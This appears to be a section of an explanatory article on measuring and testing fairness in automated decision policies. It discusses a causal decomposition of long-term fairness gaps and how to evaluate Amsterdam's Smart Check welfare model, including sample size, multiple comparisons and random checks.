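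### Tracing a gap to its causes

If the gap between groups grows after a correction, the policy may not be responsible. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, define long-term fairness as equal average gains in qualification across groups, and divide any difference into three parts. They compare three versions of events. In one, the policy operates normally. In another, it refuses everyone. The third is an artificial mixture: people move from one situation to the next as they would under the policy, but at each step they get credit only for what they would have gained if refused. If V stands for the total gain, then

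V(policy) = [V(policy) − V(mixture)] + [V(mixture) − V(refuse all)] + V(refuse all)

The first bracket is the direct effect of the decisions. The second is the delayed effect of moving people into situations where later gains are larger or smaller. The last term is what would have happened anyway. In an invented example, the totals might be:

| Source of gain | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
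| Direct effect | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Delayed effect | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Would have happened anyway | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Here a lender that removed the direct difference would still leave a gap of 8 points. It could close that gap only by doing more for B than for A, which again raises the question of whether a policy should compensate for injustices its users did not cause.

Lear and Zhang connect the direct effect to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If the groups face the same range of possible benefits, this rule eliminates the direct effect. If they don't, it may preserve the effect or even create one. In simulated lending, training a policy to equalize gains reduced the direct effect more than the delayed one. Adding benefit fairness usually lowered the lender's returns. The simulations specify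 how each decision changes a person's qualifications, which a real lender would have to estimate.

### Testing a corrected policy

An organisation should test a corrected policy on people who applied after the correction. Before using the policy, it can run the old and corrected versions in the background while staff decide as usual. Amsterdam let the model replace the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so it could no longer compare the model's decisions with theirs. The test also has to be large enough. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

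A corrected policy should be tested on more than one fairness measure, since Smart Check improved on the city's chosen measure while getting worse on another. The test should also cover combinations of groups. Before the pilot, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned the city that a model corrected for migrants as a whole might still discriminate against migrant women. But each added comparison makes a false alarm more likely. Eight groups and four measures give 32 comparisons, of which one or two would look significant by chance even if the policy were fair. The organisation should therefore decide in advance which gaps would make it stop.

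An organization using a corrected policy should repeat the test for bias whenever it retrains the policy, and also regularly in between, because the mix of applicants can change even when the policy doesn't. To detect delayed effects, it must also track what happens to people after the decision, including those it turned down.

The most important requirement is to gather some outcomes from cases the policy did not choose. If investigators look only at applications that Smart Check flags, they learn little about the errors it misses. *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council that Gemeente Amsterdam drafted in 2024, describes plans for a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role.

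Random checks subject people to investigation even when nobody suspects them. The city could reduce this harm by reviewing existing files without consequences for the applicants, as it did before the Smart Check pilot. Random selection also doesn't remove prejudice from the investigators' judgements, so investigators should not see the model's score or, where possible, the applicant's name and nationality.
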